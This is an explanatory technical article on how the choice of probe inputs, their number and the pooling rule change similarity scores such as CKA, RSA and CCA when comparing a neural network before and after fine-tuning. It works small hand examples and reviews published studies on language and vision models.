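# How the choice of input data affects comparisons of a neural network before and after fine-tuning

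## What does a before-and-after similarity score measure, and where do the inputs enter?

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network trained on a large, general dataset and training it further on a narrower one. For example, a hospital might take a language model trained on web text and train it a little more on discharge summaries. The network before fine-tuning is the base model, and the network afterward is the fine-tuned model. Both have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

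Comparing a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning shows how its behavior changed. To measure how much its internal processing changed, many researchers run the same texts or images through both versions, record the activity in one part of the network, and reduce the comparison to a single similarity score. They usually read a score near 1 as a sign that fine-tuning barely changed that part, and a low score as a sign that it changed a lot. But the score also depends on the inputs, and the same two models can score 1 on one set of sentences and 0.32 on another. An example small enough to work by hand shows why.

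### From three sentences to a representation matrix

A neural network processes an input in stages, or layers. Each layer has a fixed number of units, and for a given input each unit produces one number, its activation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than 50 similarity measures, set up the comparison in the usual way: pick a layer, feed in n inputs, and write the activations into a table with one row per input and one column per unit. This table is the representation matrix. Its number of columns, p, is the width of the layer, and its number of rows, n, is the sample size. The texts or images behind the rows are the probe inputs. (They have nothing to do with probing classifiers, which are small models that researchers train to read information out of activations.)

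A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds separate activations for every token. To get one row per sentence, the researcher must also choose a pooling rule, such as averaging the activations over all tokens or keeping only the last token's.

This example uses made-up activations for a two-unit layer in a base model and in a copy of that model fine-tuned on pharmacy leaflets.

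| Probe input | Base, unit 1 | Base, unit 2 | Fine-tuned, unit 1 | Fine-tuned, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river froze in January. | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The court dismissed the appeal. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take two tablets with food. | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The two base columns form the representation matrix X, and the two fine-tuned columns form Y. Fine-tuning changed only the entry for unit 2 on the tablets sentence, which fell from 4 to 1.

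### Linear CKA by hand

A very common score for this job is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. The linear version, which is the one most people use, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

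The formula applies to centered columns, so we first subtract each column's average over the three sentences. The base averages are 2 and 2, so the rows of X become (1, −1), (−1, −1), (0, 2). The fine-tuned averages are 2 and 1, so the rows of Y become (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0).

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY, which has one entry for each pairing of a base unit with a fine-tuned unit. An entry is far from zero when the two units rise and fall together (or in opposition) across the sentences. The entry for base unit 1 and fine-tuned unit 1 is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The other three entries are 0, so the numerator is 2² = 4.

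The denominator compares each model with itself in the same way. XᵀX has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √40, or about 6.32. YᵀY has a single non-zero entry, 2, so its norm is 2. The score is 4 / (6.32 × 2), or about 0.32.

Suppose the researcher had picked "The train left at noon" instead of the tablets sentence, and both models had produced the activations 2 and 4 on it. Then Y would equal X, and the score would be exactly 1 for the same two models.

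Kornblith and colleagues also give a second interpretation of the numerator. The table XXᵀ has a row and a column for every input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations, a measure of how alike they are. Multiplying the matching entries of the base model's and the fine-tuned model's tables and summing the products gives ‖XᵀY‖²_F again (4, in the example). So CKA compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and a sentence contributes only through its relation to the other sentences in the set.

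CKA stays at exactly 1 if fine-tuning only rotates the activations (which here includes reflecting them or reordering the units), multiplies them all by the same positive number, or adds the same vector to the activations of every input. The last change is called a mean shift, and the centering step removes it. For example, if fine-tuning had raised unit 1 by 5 on all three sentences and changed nothing else, the score would be 1.

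Invariance to rotation makes sense for networks that started from different random weights. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) points out that such networks have no unit-to-unit correspondence to preserve. The argument for invariance is weaker when comparing a network before and after fine-tuning. Unit 17 of the fine-tuned model started as unit 17 of the base model, so rotating the whole layer would be a real change unless the next layer's weights rotated to compensate. CKA would not detect the rotation.

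### RSA and the CCA family

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, the researcher makes a table of the similarity (or distance) between its representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two tables, counting each pair once. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes linear CKA and RSA as closely related, since both compare input-by-input tables.

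The two measures can still disagree badly. In the example, the distances between the three pairs of sentences are 2, 3.2 and 3.2 in the base model and 2, 1 and 1 in the fine-tuned model. The pair that was closest is now the farthest apart, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is −1, while CKA is 0.32. Three pairs is a very small sample, but the gap is a reason not to compare scores from different measures.

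RSA's invariances depend on how the researcher fills in the tables. Euclidean distances do not change under a rotation or a mean shift. Cosine similarities also stay the same under a rotation, but a mean shift changes them because it alters the angles between inputs. Klabunde and colleagues describe the original method as using Pearson correlation between activation patterns to fill in the tables and rank correlation to compare them. Their survey lists Pearson correlation as unaffected by mean shifts, but this is true only when the shift is the same in every unit, because Pearson correlation here subtracts each input's average over the units, whereas CKA subtracts each unit's average over the inputs.

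Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works differently. It looks for a weighted sum of base units and a weighted sum of fine-tuned units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then for the next-best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The simplest score is the average of these correlations. Any invertible linear change to a layer leaves it the same, including one that stretches some directions and squashes others. Suppose unit 2 had fallen from 4 to 2 on the tablets sentence, and not all the way to 1. After centering, its column shrinks to a third of its former size. The mean canonical correlation is exactly 1, while CKA is 0.60. (With so few inputs for the width, CCA would also give 1 for almost any other pair of two-unit layers.)

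Two refinements try to keep unimportant directions from counting as much as important ones:

- SVCCA, from Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first drops the low-variance directions of each representation, typically keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations of what remains.
- PWCCA, from Morcos and colleagues, takes a weighted average, with more weight on the canonical directions that account for more of the original activations.

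In both, the probe inputs determine the correlations and also which directions have enough variance to be kept or given a large weight.

| Score | Same after rotation? | Same after overall rescaling? | Same after a mean shift? | Same after any invertible linear change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA, cosine similarity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
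| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the same directions survive the cut |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The "No" for PWCCA under rotation looks odd for a CCA method. It occurs because PWCCA's weights sum absolute overlaps with individual units, and a rotation changes what those units are.

### The score belongs to two models and an input distribution

Divide XᵀY by n − 1 and it becomes the matrix of covariances between base units and fine-tuned units. The same division turns XᵀX and YᵀY into the covariance matrices of each model on its own. The divisions cancel in the CKA formula, so the score consists entirely of covariances, and each of those is a covariance over the probe inputs. As a researcher draws more and more probe inputs from some distribution P, the score settles toward

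CKA(A, B; P) = ‖Σ_AB‖²_F / (‖Σ_AA‖_F ‖Σ_BB‖_F)

where A and B are the two models and each Σ is a covariance matrix under P. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, define CKA this way, through expectations over the space of stimuli, before they introduce any method of estimating it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, write P into the notation, and it appears twice: in the averages that the centering subtracts, and in the final average over pairs of inputs. A large sample does not make P drop out.

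The three sentences show how much P can matter. Imagine a huge body of text in which a fraction q of the sentences are the tablets sentence, with the rest split evenly between the river and the court. Unit 1 then has variance 1 − q in both models. Unit 2 has variance 9q(1 − q) in the base model and none in the fine-tuned model, and the two units do not covary. Putting these into the formula gives

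CKA = 1 / √(1 + 81q²)

CKA changes with the proportions of the three sentences, even though the weights and the sentences themselves stay the same. It is 0.996 when 1% of the text is about tablets, 0.74 at 10%, and 0.32 at one third, the figure from the hand calculation.

In early work, Raghu and colleagues chose this dependence deliberately. They defined a unit's representation as its responses to a finite set of inputs from a training or validation set. They had considered using its activations on every possible input, but rejected this partly because there would be infinitely many and partly because they cared about how a unit represents a specific dataset, such as natural images, rather than how it reacts to random data.

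Morcos and colleagues found that the choice of images affected similarity scores between real networks. They trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Some groups learned the true labels, and others learned a fixed random shuffle of the labels, which they could only memorize. All of the networks reached near-zero training error. Using PWCCA at the output layer, the researchers found that the memorizing networks were highly similar to one another on the training images. On test images they were not, though the networks trained on true labels still were. Both results make sense because the memorizing networks had learned the same shuffled labels for the training images but had no shared rule for new ones. The networks in each group started from different random weights, so this is not a before-and-after comparison, but the score depends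 on P in the same way. The output layer has only ten units, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the results.

### A changed quantity and a bad estimate

Researchers often say that inputs "confound" a similarity score. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, use the word for "a factor that can systematically alter the outcome of an analysis", and add that such a dependence may be undesirable or useful, depending on the scientific goal. Their simplest example has four model neurons whose preferred angles are evenly spaced around a circle. If all four preferred angles shift by the same amount, a linear readout can still recover the stimulus angle perfectly, but the similarity between the responses to two test angles 90 degrees apart varies between 0 and one half. They note that the choice of test stimuli could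 mask or exaggerate such an effect.

For fine-tuning comparisons the word covers two problems that need different remedies.

Changing the input distribution changes the quantity being measured. Suppose one team measures CKA on a million sentences, 1% of which concern tablets, and another team uses a million sentences, 10% of which do. The first team will report about 0.996 and the second about 0.74. Both scores are correct for their distributions, so collecting another million sentences from each will not bring them closer. It would help if each team stated its input distribution P, or if both reported scores under several distributions.

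A poor sample gives a bad estimate of a fixed quantity, and more data helps in this case. Suppose the target is the 1% distribution, but a researcher draws only three sentences and happens to get one of each kind. The score is 0.32, while the true value is 0.996. Xiong and colleagues state the standard result that, for a fixed target, the expected squared error of an estimate equals its squared bias (how far off it is on average) plus its variance (how much it varies from sample to sample). They also show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so corrections can reduce the bias but not eliminate it. One source of bias is that the usual formula pairs each input with itself, and these self-pairs count for more when there are few inputs.

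Researchers comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can record every unit, which avoids a problem in neuroscience. Neuroscientists record only a fraction of the neurons in a brain region, and Chun and colleagues show that this can push a widely used CKA estimator toward zero even when two representations match perfectly.

It is also easy to mistake repeatability for accuracy in artificial networks. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which covers RSA on brain data, distinguishes conclusions that should hold for new measurements under the same conditions from conclusions that should extend to new conditions. When a neural network's randomness is switched off, the same sentences give the same score every time, so new measurements under the same conditions are guaranteed to agree, but this agreement isn't evidence about the score other sentences would give.

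The inputs affect the score through three choices. The first is which inputs to use, which sets the input distribution P. Task inputs come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, normally from a part held out of training, while general inputs resemble the pretraining data, such as Wikipedia or web text. The second is how many inputs to use relative to the width of the layer, which governs the error of the estimate. The third is which token positions to read and how to pool them, which can change the quantity being measured or add error to the estimate. Reading one badly placed token gives a poor estimate if the researcher wants a summary of the whole sentence, but if the researcher never settled on a target, the pooling rule is part of what defines the quantity.

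## Does fine-tuning look larger on task text than on general text?

In the tablets example, CKA fell as the pharmacy sentence became more common, because fine-tuning had changed the activations only on that sentence. Real fine-tuning may change them on other text too, since every input passes through the same weights. Fine-tuning a model on leaflets could change its activations on court reports as much as on leaflets. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to score the same before-and-after pair at least twice, once on task inputs and once on general inputs.

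Few researchers have compared results on task text and general text. Two studies, covering five models between them, report which kind of text gave the lower score. Text close to the fine-tuning data gave the lower score for four of the models, and ordinary web text did for the fifth.

### BERT on Wikipedia and on its own tasks

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, seem to have run the first direct test. BERT is a language model from Google that learns mainly by filling in hidden words. They used the 12-layer version, whose pretraining data was a collection of books plus English Wikipedia, so random Wikipedia sentences make natural general inputs. They fine-tuned it separately on three tasks:

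- MNLI, a set of about 433,000 sentence pairs, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other.
- SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, where the model marks the words that answer the question.
- Dependency parsing, where the model works out which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others.

They compared models using RSA, filling the tables with cosine similarities and comparing the tables by Pearson correlation. Each row of the representation matrix was one of 5,000 randomly chosen tokens in its context, so each comparison covered about 12.5 million pairs. They worried that RSA might pick up quirks of a single network that don't affect its behavior, so they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on each task, and averaged the results.

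On Wikipedia sentences, the layers nearest the input hardly changed for any task. The MNLI model changed least, and its second-to-last layer still had a similarity score of 0.84 ± 0.02 with the base model. The SQuAD model stayed close to the base model through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge around layer 4 or 5.

A separate experiment supports this depth pattern without using a similarity score. Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, so only the upper layers changed. MNLI accuracy stayed steady until the freezing reached the last two layers. SQuAD performance dropped once three or fewer layers were trainable, and parsing performance dropped with even more layers still trainable.

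Merchant and colleagues then compared the models on task inputs, again using 5,000 tokens per comparison. They gave held-out MNLI pairs to the MNLI model and its base model, and held-out questions joined to their passages to the SQuAD model and its base model. In both cases, similarity to the base model was clearly lower than on Wikipedia. The divergence was still concentrated in the top layers, so the inputs affected the apparent size of the change much more than its location. They plotted these results as curves without printing the values, so there is no exact figure for MNLI text to compare with the 0.84. They did not report the comparison for the parsing model.

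The gap between task text and Wikipedia text does not depend on whether the model has seen those particular task sentences, since scores barely moved when training examples replaced the held-out ones. The two-part format of the task inputs, which Wikipedia sentences lack, can't be the whole cause, because the trends were similar with only the first sentence of each MNLI pair or only the SQuAD question.

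The checks don't show which feature of task text makes the model look more changed. This is especially puzzling for SQuAD, where the model looked more changed even though most of the input is Wikipedia prose, like the general inputs. Perhaps the fine-tuned model processes a passage differently when a question precedes it. The single-sentence check kept the question and dropped the passage, but it would be more informative to keep the passage and drop the question. If a SQuAD passage alone scored like any other Wikipedia text, the change would be tied to the question-answering setup and not to the subject matter or style.

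### Small models fine-tuned on code

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained small language models on C4, a large collection of web pages. The models used Pythia designs, which are common in research. Some also went through midtraining, an intermediate phase in which 20% of the data was code. Liu, Neubig and Xiong then fine-tuned models with and without midtraining on 5,000 Python examples.

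For the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the researchers computed linear CKA at every layer on inputs from C4 and from APPS, a collection of programming problems. APPS is close to the fine-tuning task but comes from a different dataset than the one used for fine-tuning. On APPS, the final layer changed less during fine-tuning in models that had already been through midtraining, at all three sizes. The fine-tuned models with and without midtraining ended up very similar to each other. These effects were weaker on C4.

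The weaker effect that Liu and colleagues report on C4 is a weaker benefit from midtraining, which is a difference between two before-and-after pairs. It doesn't establish that fine-tuning on code changed the models less on web text. Fine-tuning may have hardly changed either model on C4, or it may have changed both by similar amounts. They published the CKA results only as plots, so the text isn't enough to tell which.

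Their measurements of prediction error give reason for caution about the first possibility. They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, on held-out web pages from C4. The 70-million-parameter model without midtraining had a loss of 6.15 after fine-tuning on Python, but only 4.12 after fine-tuning on LIMA, a set of 1,000 general instruction examples. At 410 million parameters, the losses were 5.03 and 3.18. The Python runs used much higher learning rates, which probably accounts for part of the difference, but fine-tuning on code clearly affected how these models handled web pages.

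### Larger models on math and general text

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report the clearest numbers in *PRISM*. They further trained three open models with about 8 billion parameters each (Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H) on roughly 27 billion tokens. The training data was rich in math, code and science but also included web pages and chat. This is much more training than ordinary fine-tuning involves, but the before-and-after comparison has the same form.

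They averaged each text's activations over its tokens and computed linear CKA at every layer, using 200 texts from each of three sources: Wikipedia, C4, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. (For layers thousands of units wide, 200 is a small sample, which tends to push CKA up.)

Granite showed the same pattern as BERT. Its final layer changed most on all three sets of inputs, but that layer scored about 0.63 on math problems and about 0.89 on both Wikipedia and C4. The gap was wider for Nemotron-H. Its score on math problems fell to about 0.41 at layer 48 and rose to 0.75 at the final layer, while its final layer scored about 0.93 on Wikipedia.

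LLaMA showed the opposite pattern. Its lowest score, about 0.71 at layer 29, was on C4, compared with about 0.78 on math. Runwal and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' original pretraining data might explain this, but they could not check because they had no access to that data. The new training mixture also contained filtered web pages, so C4 was not purely "general" text in this experiment, which may have contributed. But this can't be the full explanation, because Granite's mixture contained such pages too and Granite did not show the reversal.

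Runwal and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. They found almost no change on any input when they compared each model before and after this stage. Even at the layer with the lowest score, CKA was between 0.9993 and 0.9999 for every model on all three sets of texts. All three models, including LLaMA, had their lowest value on math, but the differences between the sets were at most 0.0006.

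These scores did not reflect how much the models' behavior had changed. LLaMA's success rate on 200 held-out competition math problems rose from 43.1% to 64.6% during the reinforcement learning stage. The probe inputs may partly explain the mismatch. For math, they were problem statements, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on the solutions it writes. Worked solutions would be closer to the new training data and might give a lower score.

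### Different parts of the same task text

*One Model to Translate Them All?* (Gain, Singh and Ekbal, 2026) shows that how large fine-tuning looks can depend heavily on which part of the task text a researcher uses. Gain and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, to translate between English and four Indian languages. They trained each English–Hindi copy on 10.1 million sentence pairs. They then computed linear CKA between each copy and the starting model twice, once on the sentences to be translated and once on their translations.

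In the English-to-Hindi model, the English sentence scored 0.60 at the final layer (layer 36) and its Hindi translation scored 0.27. Two layers earlier, the Hindi scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.72 for the English. The models that translated into Bengali, Tamil and Telugu showed the same switch. In the models that translated into English, the Indian-language text scored lower than the English at each of the last three layers.

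Gain and colleagues included no general text, so we can't tell from their results whether the models changed more on translation than on general text such as English Wikipedia. But "task inputs" is too vague a description for these models. A researcher looking at the English-to-Hindi model would conclude that fine-tuning mostly changed how it processes English if they looked only at layer 34, but Hindi if they looked only at layer 36.

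Vision offers even less direct evidence. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. One version produces discrete action tokens and the other continuous values. All four image sets in the comparison come from LIBERO, the simulated robot tasks on which both versions were trained, and none contains everyday photographs. The score is the cosine similarity between the two versions' average activations, so it measures a change in the average, which CKA removes by centering.

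The table collects these results. Unless it says otherwise, the scores compare a model before and after the training named in the first column.

| Model and further training | Study | Score | Text or images close to the training data | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Merchant and colleagues | RSA, cosine | Clearly lower than on Wikipedia (plotted only) | 0.84 at the second-to-last layer, Wikipedia |
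| BERT, SQuAD | Merchant and colleagues | RSA, cosine | Clearly lower than on Wikipedia (plotted only) | Close to base through layer 7, Wikipedia |
| Pythia family, Python code | Liu and colleagues | Linear CKA | APPS (plotted only) | C4 (plotted only) |
| Granite-3.3, math-rich mixture | Runwal and colleagues | Linear CKA | 0.63 at the final layer, GSM8K | 0.89 at the final layer, Wikipedia and C4 |
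| Nemotron-H, math-rich mixture | Runwal and colleagues | Linear CKA | 0.41 at layer 48 and 0.75 at the final layer, GSM8K | 0.93 at the final layer, Wikipedia |
| LLaMA-3.1, math-rich mixture | Runwal and colleagues | Linear CKA | 0.78, GSM8K | 0.71 at layer 29, C4 |
| All three, reinforcement learning | Runwal and colleagues | Linear CKA, lowest layer | 0.9993 to 0.9997, GSM8K | 0.9998 to 0.9999, Wikipedia and C4 |
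| Qwen-2.5-3B, English to Hindi | Gain and colleagues | Linear CKA | English: 0.72 at layer 34, 0.60 at layer 36. Hindi: 0.94 and 0.27 | None |
| OpenVLA, two fine-tuned versions | *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | Cosine of average activations | Four sets of robot images; most change in the final third of the layers | None |

### Narrow text can lower the score by itself

CKA measures change relative to how much the inputs differ from one another. A lower score on math problems than on Wikipedia therefore doesn't by itself show that training changed the model's activations more on the math problems, though it may have.

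A simplified case makes this concrete. Suppose that, over some set of inputs, every unit in the base model has variance v and no two units covary. Fine-tuning then adds a random change with variance s to each unit, unrelated to the original activations and to the changes in the other units. The covariance between each base unit and its fine-tuned counterpart is still v, while the variance of the fine-tuned unit is v + s. Putting these into the CKA formula gives

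CKA = v / (v + s)

Now suppose fine-tuning changes the activations by the same amount on both sets of inputs, with s = 1. If the Wikipedia passages are varied, with v = 9, the score is 0.90. If the math problems are more alike, with v = 3, the score is only 0.75, even though the activations changed by the same amount.

Under these assumptions, Granite's fall from 0.89 to 0.63 requires the variance on math problems to be a little over a fifth of the variance on Wikipedia. That seems possible for short word problems that all have a similar form, but Runwal and colleagues do not report the variances needed to check. LLaMA's results are some evidence against this explanation, since it scored higher on the same math problems than on C4. A similar concern applies to RSA, because a correlation tends to fall when the similarities it compares span a narrower range.

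A fairly easy control would be to take two models that differ for some reason unrelated to the task and measure their similarity on the same two sets of inputs. If they are also less similar on the task text, at least part of the gap comes from the text. The three BERT models that Merchant and colleagues pretrained separately would be suitable, since none had been trained on MNLI or SQuAD before fine-tuning. If those three were about as similar to one another on MNLI text as on Wikipedia, the case that fine-tuning caused the gap would be much stronger.

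### How the conclusion would read with one set of inputs

If Runwal and colleagues had tested Granite only on Wikipedia, they could reasonably have concluded that further training on 27 billion tokens largely preserved the model's representations, since CKA was 0.89 even in the layer that changed most. If they had tested it only on math problems, they could have concluded that the same training substantially reorganized the output layer. Both conclusions would rest on correct measurements but would be too broad unless they named the inputs.

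Merchant and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis used only Wikipedia text, and on that basis they described MNLI as involving the smallest changes to the model. The same model looked considerably more changed on MNLI sentences, which the Wikipedia results alone would not have revealed. After comparing both sets of text, they concluded that the effect of fine-tuning was largely specific to the task domain.

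Studies that use only task inputs are still common. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment, question answering and translation, and computed CKA on the task datasets. The largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where scores were around 0.7 to 0.9. This is a sound description of how the models process those tasks.

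In the same paper, they also converted each layer's activations directly into a prediction. Fine-tuning improved these predictions mostly in the later layers, and they inferred that it had not changed the models' core capabilities. Supporting that inference requires inputs from outside the fine-tuning task. Their own tests on other tasks are evidence against it, since fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on tasks of a different kind.

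A different problem arises when each model is tested on its own set of inputs. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, pretrained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned copies on more CIFAR-10 images or on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Using CKA, they compared each copy with the pretrained model on images from that copy's own task, and concluded that early layers have to change more when the new images come from a different domain. But the two scores come from different models and different images, and house numbers might give a lower score for the CIFAR-10 copy as well. Running both copies on both sets of images would show how much of the difference is due to the fine-tuning.

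## Why would one weight update move some inputs and leave others in place?

BERT and Granite looked more changed on text close to their training data than on Wikipedia, even though every input passes through the same weights. This is partly because gradient descent builds each change to a layer's weights from the inputs that the layer received during training, so the change acts most strongly on similar inputs. In a simple enough network, some inputs do not move at all.

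### A network where the effect is all or nothing

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning a whole image model with training only its last layer. Full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on images like the training images, but about 7 points less accurate on images from ten datasets that differed from the training data.

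To explain this, they analyzed a two-layer linear network. The first layer has a weight matrix W and turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into a shorter list of features, Wx, which a similarity score would compare before and after fine-tuning. The second layer has a weight vector v and combines the features into one output, vᵀWx. The n training inputs are the rows of a matrix X (raw inputs here, not activations), and each has a target output y. Fine-tuning adjusts W and v together to reduce the squared error.

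The argument about the features takes six steps:

1. The error on training input xᵢ is eᵢ = vᵀWxᵢ − yᵢ, and the loss is the sum of the eᵢ².
2. The derivative of vᵀWxᵢ with respect to W is the matrix vxᵢᵀ, so the gradient of eᵢ² is 2eᵢvxᵢᵀ.
3. Adding these up over all the training inputs gives the full gradient, 2veᵀX, where e is the column of errors. The gradient ends in X.
4. Let u be an input orthogonal to every training input, which means that Xu = 0. Multiplying the gradient by u gives 2veᵀ(Xu) = 0.
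5. Gradient descent changes W by subtracting multiples of such gradients. The errors and v differ from step to step, but every gradient ends in X. The total change ΔW therefore satisfies ΔWu = 0, and the features of u stay exactly where they were throughout training.
6. Any other input is the sum of a part s that lies in the span of the training inputs (meaning that some weighted sum of them equals s) and a part u orthogonal to them. Its features move by ΔWs, so only the first part matters.

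A made-up network with two inputs and one feature shows all three cases. The feature is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the output is v times the feature, and all three weights start at 1. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 4. Because the second input is 0, w₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1. The other two weights, w₁ and v, start equal and get equal gradients, so with small steps they grow together until both are 2 and their product is 4.

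| Input | Feature before | Feature after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training input | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1), orthogonal to it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1), a mixture | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The feature of (0, 1) did not move, but its output doubled because v changed. This effect is central to Kumar and colleagues' explanation for the loss of accuracy, in which the last layer adapts to the features that moved and then gives wrong outputs for those that did not. A perfect similarity score at one layer therefore does not prove that the model behaves as before.

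The result requires directions orthogonal to every training input, so the training inputs must span fewer than d dimensions. Kumar and colleagues imagine roughly 10,000 input dimensions, of which the training data spans 5,000. Their theorem about accuracy also assumes infinitely small training steps and good pretrained features, but the six steps above don't need these assumptions. The type of training matters more. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, would shrink the features of u too. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates can be nonzero on u even if every gradient is zero on u.

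### In real networks the gap is small

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. One test used Living-17, a dataset with 17 animal categories in which the shifted images show different kinds of the same animals. For example, the training images for bears show black and sloth bears, while the shifted ones show brown and polar bears. The researchers measured the Euclidean distance between each held-out image's features before and after fine-tuning.

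Images like the training data moved 0.0188 on average, and shifted images moved 0.0167, or 89% as far. The uncertainty on each figure is about 0.0001, so the difference is real, and it is in the predicted direction. But it is much smaller than in the linear case, where an orthogonal input does not move at all.

The results on other datasets were similar, with one exception:

| Dataset | Images like the training data | Shifted images | Distance moved, like training data | Distance moved, shifted | Shifted as a share of the other |
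|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | Some kinds of each animal | Other kinds | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 89% |
| Entity-30 | Some kinds of each object or creature | Other kinds | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 85% |
| DomainNet | Sketches | Photos, clip art and paintings | 2.08 | 1.60 | 77% |
| FMoW | Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 115% |

A fifth comparison, between CIFAR-10 and a similar set of photos called STL, also went in the predicted direction. But on FMoW the shifted images moved farther, by more than the uncertainty. One possible reason is that Kumar and colleagues reported raw distances, without dividing them by the size of the original features. If images of Africa and Europe produced larger activations, the same weight change would move them farther. Without this scaling, the rows are also not comparable with one another, and DomainNet's much larger distances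 come from a model with different pretraining.

None of the shifted images were orthogonal to the training images. A polar bear has a lot in common with a black bear, so even the linear network would move its features some of the way. The test therefore shows that similar images move by similar amounts, but not how far an unrelated image would move.

The other two factors in the gradient, v and e, affect how far everything moves. When Kumar and colleagues trained the last layer first and then fine-tuned the whole network, the Living-17 distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009. A last layer that already fits the data leaves only small errors to drive changes in the features. This doesn't always work. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a task that requires one feature the pretrained network lacks. Training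 the last layer first couldn't remove the error, and later fine-tuning damaged the pretrained features about as much as it did without that step. Letting the inner layer learn much more slowly than the outer one prevented nearly all of the damage.

The experiment also had no protected inputs, because its 4,000 random training inputs were more than enough to span the whole 500-dimensional space.

### Why depth and overlap soften the result

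The derivation depends less on linearity than it seems to. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) explain in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* that the gradient for any fully connected layer is an error signal multiplied by that layer's input. This holds with nonlinear units and common classification losses, and a version holds for convolutional layers. So in a deep network, each layer's update lies in the span of the activations that reached that layer during training.

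The trouble is that those activations usually leave no direction free. A fine-tuning set of 5,000 texts with 100 tokens each sends 500,000 vectors through a layer that may be only 4,000 units wide. With nothing orthogonal left, the useful version of the argument is a matter of degree. After one gradient step of size η, the layer's output for an input x changes by

ΔWx = −η Σᵢ δᵢ(xᵢ·x)

where δᵢ is the error signal for training input xᵢ. An input moves a lot if it has large dot products with many training inputs whose error signals point the same way. It moves less if the dot products are small or the contributions cancel.

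He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, worked out how much one training step on an input x changes the prediction for another input x′, relative to the change for x itself. In a two-layer linear network the ratio is

(x·x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1)

The 1s come from the bias, a constant the network adds to every input. For two orthogonal inputs of length 1, the ratio is 1/2, so the bias alone moves an orthogonal input half as far.

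In a network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, He and Su multiply this ratio by the share of units active on x that are also active on x′. They derive this for random weights. In the example of two orthogonal inputs, that share is about two thirds, which brings the ratio down to about one third. Nonlinearity therefore makes updates more local. In simulations on two artificial datasets, He and Su found correlations of −0.97 and −0.92 between the distance between two points and the effect that training on one had on the other. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14.

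How much training on one input changes the model's output on another depends on how similar the model's gradients are for the two inputs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in an example with handwritten digits, this similarity stays fairly stable during training. If the same is true of large language models, the base model alone would give a rough idea of which inputs will move together.

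Depth adds a second source of movement. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, splits the change in a layer's output into two parts. In the notation used here,

change in output = ΔWx + W′Δx

where W′ is the layer's new weight matrix and Δx is the change in the input that reaches the layer. The first part is zero when x is orthogonal to everything the layer was trained on. The second part is usually not zero if an earlier layer has already moved x. An input would have to escape the update at every layer to come through a deep network unchanged.

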